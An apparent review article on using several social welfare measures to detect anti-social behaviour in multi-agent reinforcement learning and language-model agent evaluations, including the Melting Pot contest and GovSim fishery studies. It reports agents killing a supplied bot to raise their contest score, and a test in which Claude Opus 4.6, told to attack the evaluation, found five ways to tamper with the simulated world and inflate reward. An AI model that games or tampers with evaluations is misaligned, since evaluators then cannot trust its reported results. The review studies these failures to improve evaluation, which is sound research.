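# Using several social welfare measures to detect anti-social behaviour in multi-agent reinforcement learning evaluations

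## Games with mixed motives and ways to measure a group's welfare

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error while acting in the same simulated world. Researchers usually judge these agents by the reward they collect, which can be misleading when other players share the world. In *Melting Pot Contest*, Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024) describe a case from a competition they ran in 2023. In a game about claiming territory, two agents from one entry killed the only other player, which the organisers had supplied, and then divided the land between themselves.

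The contest score was the average reward of only the agents under test. Suppose that each of the three players would otherwise have held ten walls. With the third player dead, the two under test can hold fifteen each, so their score rises by half, and the dead player's loss isn't counted. The organisers later concluded that several measures of social welfare, meaning how well the whole group fares, would have discouraged such conduct better.

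### Learning agents and mixed motives

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes all or part of its world, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. The world changes and the cycle repeats. The agent picks actions using a rule called its policy, often a neural network that turns the pixels of a screen into a probability for each possible move. An episode is one play of the game, and a player's return is the total reward it collects in an episode. Training adjusts the policy so that actions which led to high returns become more likely. The usual training objective, which Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023) set out in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, also discounts later rewards, so that a point now counts for more than a point in a hundred steps. An agent is not rewarded when another player does well unless the designer adds that to its reward.

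When several agents learn in the same environment, each agent's reward depends on what the others do. The others' behaviour changes as they train, so a policy that worked early on can fail later even if the game's rules don't change.

How hard it is to score such agents depends on how their rewards relate. In a purely cooperative game, all players receive the same reward, so one number measures everyone's success. In a purely competitive game such as chess, the rewards sum to zero and each player tries to win. In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly conflict and partly coincide. The players end with different returns, and there is no obvious way to decide which of two sets of returns is better. Machine-learning research has leaned towards conflict. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) found that around 10 to 15% of the multi-agent citations in machine-learning and reinforcement-learning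 papers went to work on conflicting interests, compared with 2% in economics papers and 4% in other multi-agent papers.

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard small example of mixed motives. Two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. In each cell below, player 1's payoff comes first.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
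| **Player 1 defects** | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each player gets one point more by defecting, whatever the other does. But if both defect, they get 2 each, when they could have had 4 each by cooperating. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov Games* (Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues, 2026) lists the inequalities that make a game a social dilemma of this sort. Mutual cooperation must pay more than mutual defection (4 against 2) and lone cooperation (4 against 1). Players must also have a reason to defect, which can be greed (5 against 4) or fear (2 against 1). Finally, two cooperators must earn more in total than a defector and its victim (8 against 6), since otherwise the pair could do at least as well by taking turns exploiting each other.

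Clean Up, one of the contest's games, involves the same conflict, but it plays out over time and space. Seven players share a river and an orchard, and apples grow only while somebody keeps the river free of dirt. Players are rewarded for eating apples but not for cleaning. Each player does best by eating while the others clean, but if all seven try this, the apples stop growing.

### Three welfare functions

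A social welfare function turns all players' returns into one number for the group. Three are common in this literature. Utilitarian welfare is the sum of the returns. Nash welfare, named after the mathematician John Nash, is their product. Rawlsian or egalitarian welfare, named after the philosopher John Rawls, is the smallest return in the group. The label "Rawlsian" is loose because Rawls wanted to compare people's shares of primary goods, such as income and opportunity, rather than their welfare, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* points out. He also broke ties among the worst-off by looking at the second-worst-off.

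Two players might receive payoffs of (4, 4) or (2, 6). Utilitarian welfare, the sum of the payoffs, is 8 in both cases. Nash welfare, their product, is higher for the even split (16 versus 12), and so is Rawlsian welfare, their minimum (4 versus 2).

The difference is larger in Clean Up. Suppose two players clean all day and the other five eat seven apples each. The sum is 35, while the product and the minimum are both 0. If all seven take turns cleaning the river and eat five apples each, the sum is still 35, but the minimum is 5 and the product is 78,125. Trivedi and colleagues consider sharing the work the more reliable solution, but an evaluator who looked only at the sum would have no reason to prefer it.

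Xu and colleagues object to the sum because it can favour outcomes that are efficient but very unequal. They give the example of a healthy person who, under strict utilitarianism, ought to give a kidney to a stranger. They use the product instead. Maximising a product is the same as maximising the sum of the logarithms, and on a logarithmic scale a rise from 1 to 2 counts as much as a rise from 10 to 20. Gains to a badly off player therefore carry more weight, though gains to the others still count. Under the minimum, gains to the others don't count until the worst-off player has caught up.

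The product has drawbacks too. It is 0 whenever any player gets 0, however well the others do, and it gives (−2, −6) the same score as (2, 6), which is 12. Xu and colleagues avoid negative numbers by subtracting the lowest payoff any player can get from every payoff. Nash's bargaining theory multiplies the players' gains over a fallback point, which is what each would get without an agreement. The choice of fallback can change which outcome ranks higher. With a fallback of (1, 1), the outcome (4, 4) scores 3 × 3 = 9 and (2, 6) scores 1 × 5 = 5. With a fallback of (0, 4), the same outcomes score 4 × 0 = 0 and 2 × 2 = 4.

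An evaluator who has every player's return can compute all three with little extra work. Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, do so for deals between language models, as a safeguard against models that jointly raise the total at one player's expense. Unlike these three, measures of equality alone, such as one built on the Gini coefficient, ignore how much there is to share, so they rate (1, 1) and (4, 4) the same.

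### One family, and the choice of p

The sum, the product and the minimum are all members of one family, the power mean:

W_p = ((1/N) Σ R_i^p)^(1/p)

Here N is the number of players, R_i is the return of player i, and p is a number the evaluator picks. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) defines the formula only for positive returns.

At p = 1 the formula is the ordinary average, the sum divided by N, so it ranks outcomes in the same order as the sum when the number of players is fixed.

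The exponent 1/p is undefined at p = 0, but the formula has a limit there. For p close to 0, R^p is approximately 1 + p·ln R, so the average inside the bracket is about 1 + p·m, where m is the mean of the ln R values. As p approaches 0, (1 + p·m)^(1/p) tends to e^m. This limit is the Nth root of the product of the R values, so it ranks outcomes in the same order as Nash welfare.

As p goes to minus infinity, the generalised mean approaches the smallest return. At p = −10, for instance, the mean of (2, 6) is 2.14, because the return of 2 contributes about 59,000 times as much as the return of 6 to the average of the returns raised to the power p.

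| p | W_p of (2, 6) | Welfare function |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.47 | |
| 1 | 4.00 | utilitarian |
| 0 (limit) | 3.46 | Nash |
| −1 | 3.00 | |
| −∞ (limit) | 2.00 | Rawlsian |

The even split (4, 4) scores 4 at every p, so the gap between 4 and an entry in the table shows how much that measure penalises inequality. The entries fall as p falls because, as Pardeshi and colleagues prove, a power mean never decreases when p increases. Above p = 1, the measures reward inequality and score (2, 6) higher than (4, 4). As p goes to infinity, the power mean approaches the largest single return, a measure that Armstrong and Mattei (2026), in *Optimal Voting*, include as a special case and describe as largely representing unfairness. Economists exclude values of p above 1 with the Pigou–Dalton principle, which says that a transfer from a better-off to a worse-off person should raise welfare. *Improved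 Algorithms for Nash Welfare in Linear Bandits* (2026) notes that the principle restricts p to at most 1. Strictly, it requires p below 1, since at p = 1 a transfer leaves the average unchanged.

Pardeshi and colleagues cite a result that only welfare functions in this family satisfy a short list of axioms, including monotonicity (raising someone's return never lowers welfare), symmetry (swapping the players' names changes nothing) and scale invariance (changing the unit for everyone at once doesn't change the ranking). Someone who accepts the axioms still has to choose p on other grounds.

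The outcome (2, 6) is richer but less equal than (3, 3), and at p = −1 the two tie at exactly 3. For any larger p, (2, 6) scores higher, and for any smaller p, (3, 3) does. Two evaluators who choose p = 0 and p = −2 can therefore agree on every fact about an episode but disagree about whether it went well. In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026) use the terms of welfare economics to make the general point that any specific welfare function requires normative "value judgments". Trivedi and colleagues defined cooperation by the sum and explained in a footnote that they did so for simplicity, to avoid taking a stance on the best way to aggregate. But using the sum is also a stance, because it sets p = 1, which applies no penalty for inequality.

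The choice of welfare measure matters most in mixed-motive games. In a purely cooperative game, all returns are equal, so W_p is the same for every p. In a purely competitive game, the returns always sum to zero, so their sum is uninformative.

### Comparing returns between players

Adding one player's points to another's assumes that the points mean the same thing for both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes several comparisons that a welfare function might need. A unit comparison weighs a gain to one person against a gain to another. A level comparison establishes which of two people is better off. A zero comparison establishes whether somebody is above or below some meaningful zero. The sum needs unit comparisons, and the minimum needs level comparisons. The table shows how changing the scale of one player's returns affects the two earlier outcomes.

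| Change of scale | Outcomes | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (4, 4) and (2, 6) | 8 and 8 | 16 and 12 | 4 and 2 |
| player 2's returns × 10 | (4, 40) and (2, 60) | 44 and 62 | 160 and 120 | 4 and 2 |
| player 2's returns ÷ 10 | (4, 0.4) and (2, 0.6) | 4.4 and 2.6 | 1.6 and 1.2 | 0.4 and 0.6 |
| player 1's returns + 10 | (14, 4) and (12, 6) | 18 and 18 | 56 and 72 | 4 and 6 |

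Rescaling one player's rewards breaks the tie in the sum, in either direction, and can reverse the order of the minima. The product, or Nash welfare, keeps its order under rescaling. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) counts this as a practical advantage, since designers need not tune the relative scales of the rewards. Moving the zero point can change the product's order, however, so Nash welfare needs a meaningful zero point for every player, though not a common unit.

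An evaluator who avoids such comparisons has few rules left for ranking outcomes. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with at least three outcomes and no comparisons between people, only a dictatorship can give a consistent ranking whatever people's preferences are, respect unanimity, and rank any two outcomes without regard to a third. A dictatorship follows one person's strict preferences regardless of everyone else's. Ranking outcomes by a single player's return is such a rule, and it makes no comparison. The contest's score still compares players when it averages over several agents under test, because it adds their returns together while leaving out everyone else's.

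In most of these games the assumption is fairly harmless. If an apple is worth one point to every player, the designer has fixed a common unit and a common zero, and the returns are closer to counts of a resource than to reports of happiness. The assumption becomes a problem again when a game rewards players at different rates, because a low return may then mean that a player fared badly or only that the player's reward rate was low.

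### What makes behaviour anti-social

A low welfare score shows that at least one player had a poor outcome, which can happen without anti-social behaviour. In these evaluations, behaviour is anti-social if it makes other players worse off without protecting or improving the group's welfare. Two other causes can produce similar scores.

Low welfare can result from incompetence. Seven untrained agents in Clean Up wander about, the river fills with dirt, and all of them finish with returns near zero. Every welfare function gives a low value, yet no agent has gained at another's expense. In the territory game, the two attackers get high returns and their victim gets a low one. Trivedi and colleagues compare this kind of harm to a negative externality, the economists' term for a cost that falls on people outside a transaction. Incompetence and anti-social behaviour are not always easy to distinguish.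 An agent that never cleans the river may have failed to learn how, or it may have learned that others will do the job.

The other is punishment. Some of the contest's prisoner's dilemma scenarios contain bots that cooperate until a player defects on them and then defect in every later round. Suppose a simple version of the game runs for ten rounds with the payoffs given earlier. A player who always defects against such a bot collects 5 points in the first round and 2 in each of the other nine, for a total of 23, and the bot gets 19. If the bot had kept cooperating, the defector would have had 50 and the bot 10. Retaliation therefore cuts the combined total from 60 to 42, which looks destructive when judged by that one episode's returns. But it also means that defecting earns 23 where cooperating would have earned 40, so a learner that trains against such bots has good reason to cooperate,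 which would raise the combined total to 80.

The case for the punisher depends on how other players respond to it over many episodes, or at least many rounds, and on how patient it is. Other bots in the same contest retaliate only after a second or third defection, so they can tolerate a single mistake by a partner. A bot that retaliates forever after one mistake can hold both sides at 2 points a round for the rest of the game. Whether that still protects anyone's welfare depends on how often its partners make mistakes.

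## Early studies that used several outcome measures

When an agent learns alone, its return usually rises as it improves, so a researcher can follow its progress with one number. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) found that this does not hold when several agents share a resource. Their agents became so good at gathering apples that they ended up with fewer of them. Perolat and colleagues concluded that "no scalar metric" can adequately track a group with mixed motives, and they introduced four measures that researchers still use.

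### The commons game and its four measures

In the commons game, players collect apples that grow back only if other apples are within two squares. At each step, an empty spot has a 1% chance of growing an apple if one or two apples are that close, 5% if there are three or four, and 10% if there are more. Once players have picked a patch bare, it stays bare until the episode ends after 1,000 steps. An agent playing alone on a small map learned to leave enough apples for regrowth and came close to the best possible policy. When there are other players, they are likely to take the apples that an agent leaves.

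Players also have a beam that removes anyone it hits from the game for 25 steps. A hit doesn't directly change either player's score, but the target can't collect apples while it is out, and the attacker has spent time aiming.

With R_i and N as before, and T for the number of steps, efficiency is the group's total reward per step:

U = (Σ R_i) / T

For a fixed episode length, this ranks outcomes exactly as utilitarian welfare does. Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of income inequality:

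E = 1 − (Σ_i Σ_j |R_i − R_j|) / (2N Σ R_i)

Suppose three players collect 60, 30 and 10 apples. The differences between their totals are 30, 50 and 20, which add up to 100. The double sum counts each difference twice, giving 200. The denominator is 2 × 3 × 100 = 600, so equality is 1 − 200/600, or about 0.67. An even split scores 1. If one player takes everything, the score is 1/3 rather than 0, because the formula's minimum for N players with no negative returns is 1/N.

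Sustainability is the average time at which players collect their rewards:

S = (1/N) Σ t_i

Here t_i is the mean step at which player i receives a reward. A group that harvests steadily for 1,000 steps scores about 500, and one that strips the field evenly over the first 200 steps scores about 100. Each player's mean counts equally, regardless of how many apples that player collected.

Peace is the average number of players in the game at any moment:

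P = (NT − player-steps spent removed) / T

With twelve players and no removals, P is 12.

### How the measures moved during training

For roughly the first 900 episodes, the agents had learned little, yet efficiency was close to its peak. They began by moving at random and eating the apples they came across, which left plenty to seed new ones. The agents found no use for the beam and soon stopped firing it, so peace rose. But sustainability was already falling because they were learning to head for the densest patches.

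Every agent then harvested as fast as it could, and at the worst point the apples were gone about 500 steps into an episode. The agents collected less than half as many apples as they had when they acted at random.

Recovery began at around episode 1,500, when the agents learned that removing a rival while apples were scarce left more for them. They gradually began to remove rivals when apples were plentiful too. Peace fell steadily, while efficiency and sustainability rose to slightly above their original levels. Because some players were always out of the game, fewer were harvesting at once and the patches had time to regrow. In a version without the beam, sustainability ended up considerably lower.

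Efficiency was about the same at the start and end of training, although the agents began as peaceful beginners and ended as skilled fighters. The peace measure distinguishes the two stages, but a low value doesn't prove anti-social behaviour, because some removals kept the field from being depleted. Perolat and colleagues tested how many removals were useful by mixing agents that used the beam with agents that didn't. After 3,000 episodes of training, an agent was better off using the beam whatever the others did, which pushes every agent towards fighting. However, the group's average return was highest when seven players didn't use it, so some removals helped the group but too many lowered its return.

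In one experiment on what happens when players can keep others out, only one of twelve agents had the beam. That agent settled in a small territory, drove the others away and harvested sustainably, collecting more apples than they did. The unarmed agents mostly exhausted the rest of the map.

In another experiment, all twelve agents were armed, and the researchers varied the walls on the map. Equality was lower on maps where each region had a single entrance, which one agent could guard, than on maps with extra entrances or no walls. The first agent to learn to defend a region could take most of the rewards for a long time. Its lead eventually faded on one of the single-entrance maps, but the other agents never caught up on the second, where one region had denser and therefore faster-growing apples. The researchers concluded that sustainable harvesting emerges more readily in privatised zones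 and that inequality grows as it gets easier to exclude others. They gave no efficiency figures for these four maps, so the experiment doesn't establish whether, or by how much, the group's total return rose with inequality.

### Measuring who does the work

All four measures record what players receive or when they are absent. But much of what matters in Clean Up, the river-and-orchard game, is work that earns no reward. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) therefore changed the set of measures in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, which studied five-player versions of Clean Up and of Harvest, a close relative of the commons game. Their beam took 50 points from its target and 1 from its user instead of removing the target, so there were no absences for the peace measure to count. They kept efficiency, equality and sustainability, and for Clean Up they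 added contribution to the public good, the total number of waste squares that players clean.

Some of the agents compared were ordinary learners. Others had a penalty in their training signal whenever they were ahead of the rest, a crude model of guilt, or whenever they were behind, a crude model of envy. In Clean Up, the guilt penalty raised both contributions and the group's return. In these groups of five, two agents consistently did large amounts of cleaning. The envy penalty didn't help there, because fining a free-rider doesn't make cleaning more attractive.

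In Harvest, envy worked best, even when only one agent in five had it. That agent fined players who overharvested, and the apples lasted. Hughes and colleagues plotted the number of apples eaten separately from the group's return, which showed that fines had wiped out much of the gain. Each fine lowers the group's return by 51 points, the equivalent of 51 apples. Both measures were needed to show how healthy the orchard was and how much enforcement reduced the return.

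Contribution has a gap of its own, since it is a total. If a group cleans 200 squares, the measure doesn't register whether two players did it all or five players did 40 each. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, filled this gap by applying the Gini formula to labour. With L_i for the number of steps player i spends cleaning, their measure is

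M = 1 − (Σ_i Σ_j |L_i − L_j|) / (2(N − 1) Σ L_i)

The N − 1 rescales M so that it is 0 when one player does everything. The paper makes the same change to the equality formula, so the split of 60, 30 and 10 apples scores 0.5 instead of 0.67. Equality figures from different papers are therefore not always comparable.

Wei and colleagues tested pairs of agents in a hard version of Clean Up in which the cleaning beam failed half the time. When agents were trained on their own reward or on the average of both players' rewards, one cleaned and the other ate in all ten runs, and M was 0. When agents were trained to value the other player's return and an even split, both became cleaners in nine of ten runs, and M averaged 0.74. The pairs trained on average reward did almost as much total cleaning as these pairs but collected 42% less, so the difference in total cleaning alone can't explain the shortfall.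 Wei and colleagues attribute it to the uneven division of labour, but the different training signals may also have contributed.

Players can also earn equal returns while doing unequal work. Suppose there are two pairs of players, and each player collects 20 apples. In the first pair, both players clean for 100 steps. In the second, one player cleans for 200 steps, and the other never cleans but leaves its partner enough apples. Equality is 1 for both pairs, but M is 1 for the first and 0 for the second. Wei and colleagues saw a milder version of this among agents trained with the penalties that Hughes and colleagues had used. These agents had fairly equal returns, mainly because the free-rider shared some apples, but they divided the labour less evenly than the agents trained to value both altruism and fairness.

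Measuring labour is useful mainly because it helps to predict what an agent will do with different partners. A free-rider who shares does well next to a cleaner, but two such free-riders would have nothing to share. Labour arguably adds nothing to a measure of the players' welfare, because if points are all a player can gain or lose, a cleaner with 20 apples is as well off as anyone else with 20 apples. M is also easy to misread. It is 1 even when both players clean for a single step and the orchard dies, and it is lower when players specialise, although the groups with two dedicated cleaners in the 2018 study did well. Calculating M also requires deciding which actions count as work. Harvest has no such action, because cooperating there means leaving apples alone, and Wei and colleagues reported only efficiency and equality for it.

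### Where equality misleads

Equality of returns is also misleading when players start with unequal opportunities. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) describes a prisoner's dilemma in which one prisoner has an earlier conviction and serves five extra years whatever happens. If that prisoner betrays a partner who stays silent, the betrayer serves five years and the victim three, so a raw comparison makes the betrayer look like the one treated badly. Demir and colleagues rescale each player's outcomes so that its worst possible outcome is 0 and its best is 1, which gives the betrayer 1 and the victim 0. They were concerned with training, where raw comparisons can push agents to defect, but evaluations that report raw equality have the same problem.

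The formula also requires non-negative returns. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026) used a version of Clean Up in which cleaning costs a point, and one method's average equality was −1.75. The denominator contains the total return, so the fraction becomes very large when losses nearly cancel gains. Returns of 10 and −6 give an equality of −1, while returns of −2 and −6 give 1.25, which is higher than the value of 1 for perfect equality.

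The same experiments provide good evidence for reporting several measures anyway. Gallego had language models write the code that controlled ten players, then revise it three times using the results. He gave the model only the average reward in one condition and added the four measures from 2017 in the other, but still told it to maximise reward. In Clean Up, the extra measures raised the efficiency of Gemini 3.1 Pro's programs from 1.79 to 2.75 and that of Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 1.14 to 1.37. In Gathering, a simpler apple game, they made almost no difference.

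Gallego's explanation is that a poor reward in Clean Up can come from having too few cleaners, so that the orchard produces too few apples, or too many, so that cleaning loses more reward than it gains. Both mistakes can produce the same average reward, but the first lowers sustainability and the second lowers equality, so a model given those measures can use them to decide whether to add or remove cleaners. The explanation fits the code the models wrote, which adjusted the number of cleaners to the pollution when they had the extra measures and kept the number constant when they didn't. However, there were only three runs per condition, and the ranges for Clean Up overlapped.

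### Language models in a shared fishery

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) applied the approach to language model agents. In the fishing version of their simulation, GovSim, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Whatever they leave doubles each month, up to that limit, so together they can take 50 tons a month indefinitely. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses. A run lasts at most twelve months.

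Like the 2017 paper, Piatti and colleagues reported several measures. They recorded how long the resource survived and what share of runs lasted the full year. They redefined efficiency as the total catch as a share of the 600 tons the group could have taken sustainably, and kept the 2017 formula for equality. They also added over-use, the share of individual catches that exceed what the whole group could sustainably take that month.

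The models they tested are now old, but the results illustrate that equality does not measure how much there is to share. Agents running on Llama-3-70B exhausted the resource in the first month of every run. Their efficiency was 16.7% (100 tons out of 600), and their equality was 91%. GPT-4o, the best of the fifteen models, sustained the resource for the full year in 53% of runs, with an efficiency of 55% and an equality of 94%. Equality did fall, from 94% to 72%, when the researchers added a greedy newcomer to four GPT-4o agents, and the average total catch per agent fell by almost half.

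Some of the measures stopped being informative as models changed. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, ran newer models in a variant of the fishery and found that individual over-use never exceeded 1.08% of catches. The groups still overfished, so Rehm counted the rounds in which the combined catch was too large. These made up between about 20% and 60% of rounds in the main comparisons, depending mostly on how scarce the fish were. Survival can also fail to distinguish models. When fish were plentiful and the agents could pass laws, GPT-5.4 Mini and Qwen 3.5 122B both kept all five agents alive in every run, but GPT-5.4 Mini's efficiency was 70% and Qwen's was 100%. A group gets 70% if each agent catches only the seven units it needs to survive, out of the ten it could have had.

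Group totals can also hide how much one powerful agent takes. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) let one of four agents, the boss, choose last, after seeing what the others took. With GPT-5 agents, every run still lasted the full twelve rounds, efficiency stayed at its maximum and the total payoff rose slightly, from 925 to 942. But the boss took 37% of what the others left, compared with 20% if all four had taken equal sustainable shares. For this reason, Borah measured the boss's take separately. The paper also counted over-use by role.

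### Why these measures faced no pressure

*Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) and *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (2026) still report all four measures from the 2017 set. *Theory of Scene* (2026) evaluates its GovSim runs only by survival and total catch, which leaves out how the agents divided the catch.

A list of measures doesn't determine which group of agents did better when the measures disagree. In the commons game, the fighters at the end of training had slightly higher efficiency than the beginners but much lower peace. Perolat and colleagues didn't need to rank the two groups, because they wanted to explain what had happened. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) had to weight the measures to compare GovSim conditions compactly, and it emphasised survival and over-use. Melting Pot, the test suite behind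 the 2023 contest, avoided the problem by keeping such measures secondary, as Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues proposed in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021).

In nearly all of these studies, the same researchers chose the measures, trained or prompted the agents, and calculated the results afterwards. No outside teams were competing for a ranking, so nobody had a reason to build agents that scored well on equality or peace while doing harm that the measures missed. Gallego tested what happens when there is such a reason by telling Claude Opus 4.6 to attack the evaluation. The model found five ways to tamper with the simulated world, some of which multiplied the reward by up to 59 while also improving the social measures.

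## Why Melting Pot and its 2023 contest ranked agents by focal return

Several measures together can describe how a group of agents behaves, but a researcher who wants to know which of two algorithms is better needs a ranking. When Leibo and colleagues published Melting Pot in 2021, multi-agent reinforcement learning had no widely accepted test for such comparisons. They followed the example of image recognition, where researchers test every classifier on the same pictures, none of which it saw in training.

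Agents that train together adapt to one another, so a group can do well among its own members and fail when an unfamiliar agent joins. Leibo and colleagues give the example of a company that makes self-driving cars. The company can't know in advance whether its cars will make up most of the traffic or be a few among many human drivers and rival cars, and they have to drive well in either case.

### How a Melting Pot test works

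Building a new test world takes about as much work as building a new computer game. But in a multiplayer game, changing the other players also changes the task, so one world can serve for many tests. In Melting Pot, the substrate is the world, including its map, objects and rules. The focal population is the agents under test, and the background population is the players that the evaluators supply. A scenario combines a substrate with a background population and a fixed number of players from each population.

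A researcher first trains agents on the substrate, for as long as they like and by any method. The agents can learn from information about other players' rewards, although they won't have it during the test. They aren't allowed to train against the background players.

The evaluators make the background players, or bots, in advance. They decide how a bot should behave, reward it for that behaviour during training, and reject it if it behaves differently in 10 to 30 trial episodes. For more complicated behaviour, they train several simple skills and write a short program that switches between them. One bot in Clean Up, the river-and-orchard game, cleans only while others are cleaning.

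For the test, the evaluators fill each focal seat by drawing a policy at random from the researcher's submission. The draws are independent, so a researcher can't rely on a fixed division of labour. If a submission has one policy that only cleans and one that only eats, two focal seats will both get the eating policy a quarter of the time. The agents then play with the bots without further training.

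In resident mode, focal players outnumber the bots, and the test is usually whether they keep cooperating when a few strangers join. In visitor mode, focal players are the minority and often have to adapt to the majority's habits. The main text of the contest report by Trivedi and colleagues mistakenly gives the same condition, more focal players than bots, for both modes, but the appendix defines them correctly.

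The 2021 version also had a universalization mode, in which copies of a single policy controlled every player. It tested what would happen if everyone behaved the same way.

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) enlarged the suite from more than 80 scenarios to more than 250. It also let players in the same game have different roles, such as a preference for red or green berries, but kept the same scoring method.

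### The score and the case for it

The score in each scenario is the focal per-capita return:

F = (1/m) Σ c_i E[R_i]

The sum runs over all N players. R_i is the return of player i, and c_i is 1 for a focal player and 0 for a bot. m is the number of focal players, and E is the average over the random draws of players and chance events in the game.

Suppose five players have average returns of 12, 8, 3, 1 and 0, and the first two are focal. Then F = (12 + 8)/2 = 10. If the three bots had 30 points each, or none at all, F would still be 10. (The contest report ends the sum at m instead of N, which gives the same result only if the focal players come first in the list.)

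Leibo and colleagues chose this score because they wanted a "rigorous and clearly interpretable" number for comparing algorithms and drawing attention to unsolved problems. It also directly measures whether agents can cope with strangers. In two coordination games, their agents that trained on the average reward of the whole group did about as well in training as agents that trained on their own reward. But in the test scenarios, the group-reward agents scored close to an agent that moved at random, because they had met only cooperators in training and had not learned to deal with defectors.

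Total return would have made this weakness harder to see. In the contest's version of the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 3 points each, while a lone cooperator gets 0 and the defector gets 5. When a bot exploits a cooperating agent, the agent's return falls from 3 to 0, but the pair's total falls only from 6 to 5.

Agapiou and colleagues also favour focal return because it can rank agents across the whole Melting Pot suite, including the purely competitive games, where total return is always zero and so can't rank them.

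Another argument for focal return, which the designers do not make, is that it gives submitted agents credit only for the points they collected. When one submitted agent joins seven bots, the evaluators built seven of the eight players who contribute to the total. Focal return still depends on the bots, but it does not include their points.

These are good reasons to score focal return, but not to make it the only score. The zero-sum problem did not arise in the contest, because the organisers chose four mixed-motive games, in which total return can rise and fall. The argument about credit is weaker than it looks, because every entry meets the same bots. If the bots do worse with one entry than with another over many episodes, the difference between the entries is the likely cause.

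### The secondary measures

The designers had anticipated part of this. In both 2021 and 2022, they proposed two secondary measures for the same scenarios. The first was background per-capita return, the average return of the bots. It could show whether the focal players' success had side effects for the bots, and the designers thought it might indicate how trained agents would affect people. The second was the inequality of the bots' returns, which could show whether any benefit or harm was shared fairly. They adapted this from the equality measure in the 2017 commons study.

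Leibo and colleagues tried both measures in an appendix. They compared three learning algorithms, each in an ordinary version trained on its own reward and a prosocial version trained on the group's average reward. On average, the bots did better alongside the prosocial versions. The exceptions were games that need close teamwork, such as cooking, where the prosocial agents had not learned their tasks and so made poor partners. Equality among the bots usually didn't fall. In Chicken, a game in which mutual aggression is the worst outcome, it fell slightly while the bots' average return rose sharply, probably because only some bots found a cooperator to exploit.

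However, the prosocial versions had lower focal return overall than the ordinary ones. So in 2021, which kind of training looked better already depended on the measure, although the averages covered different sets of scenarios. The designers treated focal return as the result and background return as extra information for anyone with a practical application in mind.

The appendix also left out every scenario in resident mode, where focal players are the majority, because these had too few bots for a reliable average. The analysis would therefore have excluded the contest incident in which two agents from one entry killed the only bot in a territory game.

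### What the contest was meant to encourage

The organisers of the 2023 contest wanted to promote cooperative intelligence, a more ambitious aim than comparing algorithms. Trivedi and colleagues define it informally as an agent's capacity to reach its own goals in ways that also raise social welfare, across many environments and many kinds of other agents. They adapted the definition from the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who had described intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and added the requirement about welfare. Under the contest's definition, an agent falls short if it gives everything away and so fails to achieve its own goals, or if it gets rich by robbing its neighbours and so fails to promote welfare.

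The organisers also wanted differential progress, which means advancing skills that reliably raise social welfare faster than "dual-use" skills, which are as useful for harm as for good. The idea had come up in the Cooperative AI Foundation's 2022 seminar *Differential Progress in Cooperative AI*, where Jesse Clifton and Sammy Martin argued that even skills central to cooperation can reduce welfare.

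One example is commitment, the ability to bind oneself to a future action so that others believe it will happen. Two players in a prisoner's dilemma would both gain if each could commit to cooperating as long as the other did. But a player could also commit to wrecking a neighbour's property unless the neighbour hands over half of it. If the attacker couldn't commit, the neighbour might refuse and expect it to back down, since carrying out the threat would use up the attacker's time and perhaps some of its own property. Commitment makes the threat believable, so the neighbour gives in and the attacker gains without having to carry it out.

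Understanding other agents is another example. A player can use its knowledge of what others want to propose a deal that suits everyone, or its knowledge of what they will believe to deceive them. *7 Back-fire Risks*, from the Cooperative AI Foundation's introductory course, adds punishment, which can uphold a fair rule or enforce extortion. Nearly any skill that gives an agent influence over others can be misused.

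The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that helped to run the contest, says it wants to fund research that advances cooperative capabilities relative to dual-use ones. In its course, the foundation compares the problem of identifying those capabilities to developing seat belts before fast cars, and acknowledges that nobody yet has a clear answer for cooperative AI. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* suggests a few candidates. Cheap talk, meaning messages that an agent can send without lowering its own payoff, may favour cooperation because listeners can ignore unhelpful messages. Contracts that bind several parties may be safer than commitments by one party.

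The same paper offers a reason to worry less about dual use. If everyone gets better at coercion, the gains may largely cancel out, as they do when two chess players both train, while gains in cooperation add up. But this argument depends on the skills spreading widely. In Melting Pot, the bots are fixed before the test, so they can't improve to offset an entrant's more coercive agent.

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* also warned in 2020 that better cooperation within a group may harm people outside it. For example, bidders who collude in an auction cooperate at the seller's expense.

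### The four games

The organisers picked four substrates that call for different kinds of cooperation.

| Substrate | Players | What earns points | How a player can harm another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix: Arena | 8 | encounters with other players | defecting |
| Clean Up | 7 | apples | removing a player for 50 steps; leaving others to clean |
| Allelopathic Harvest | 16 | ripe berries | freezing, fining or removing a player; replanting berries |
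| Territory: Rooms | 9 | painted walls | killing a player; taking or destroying walls |

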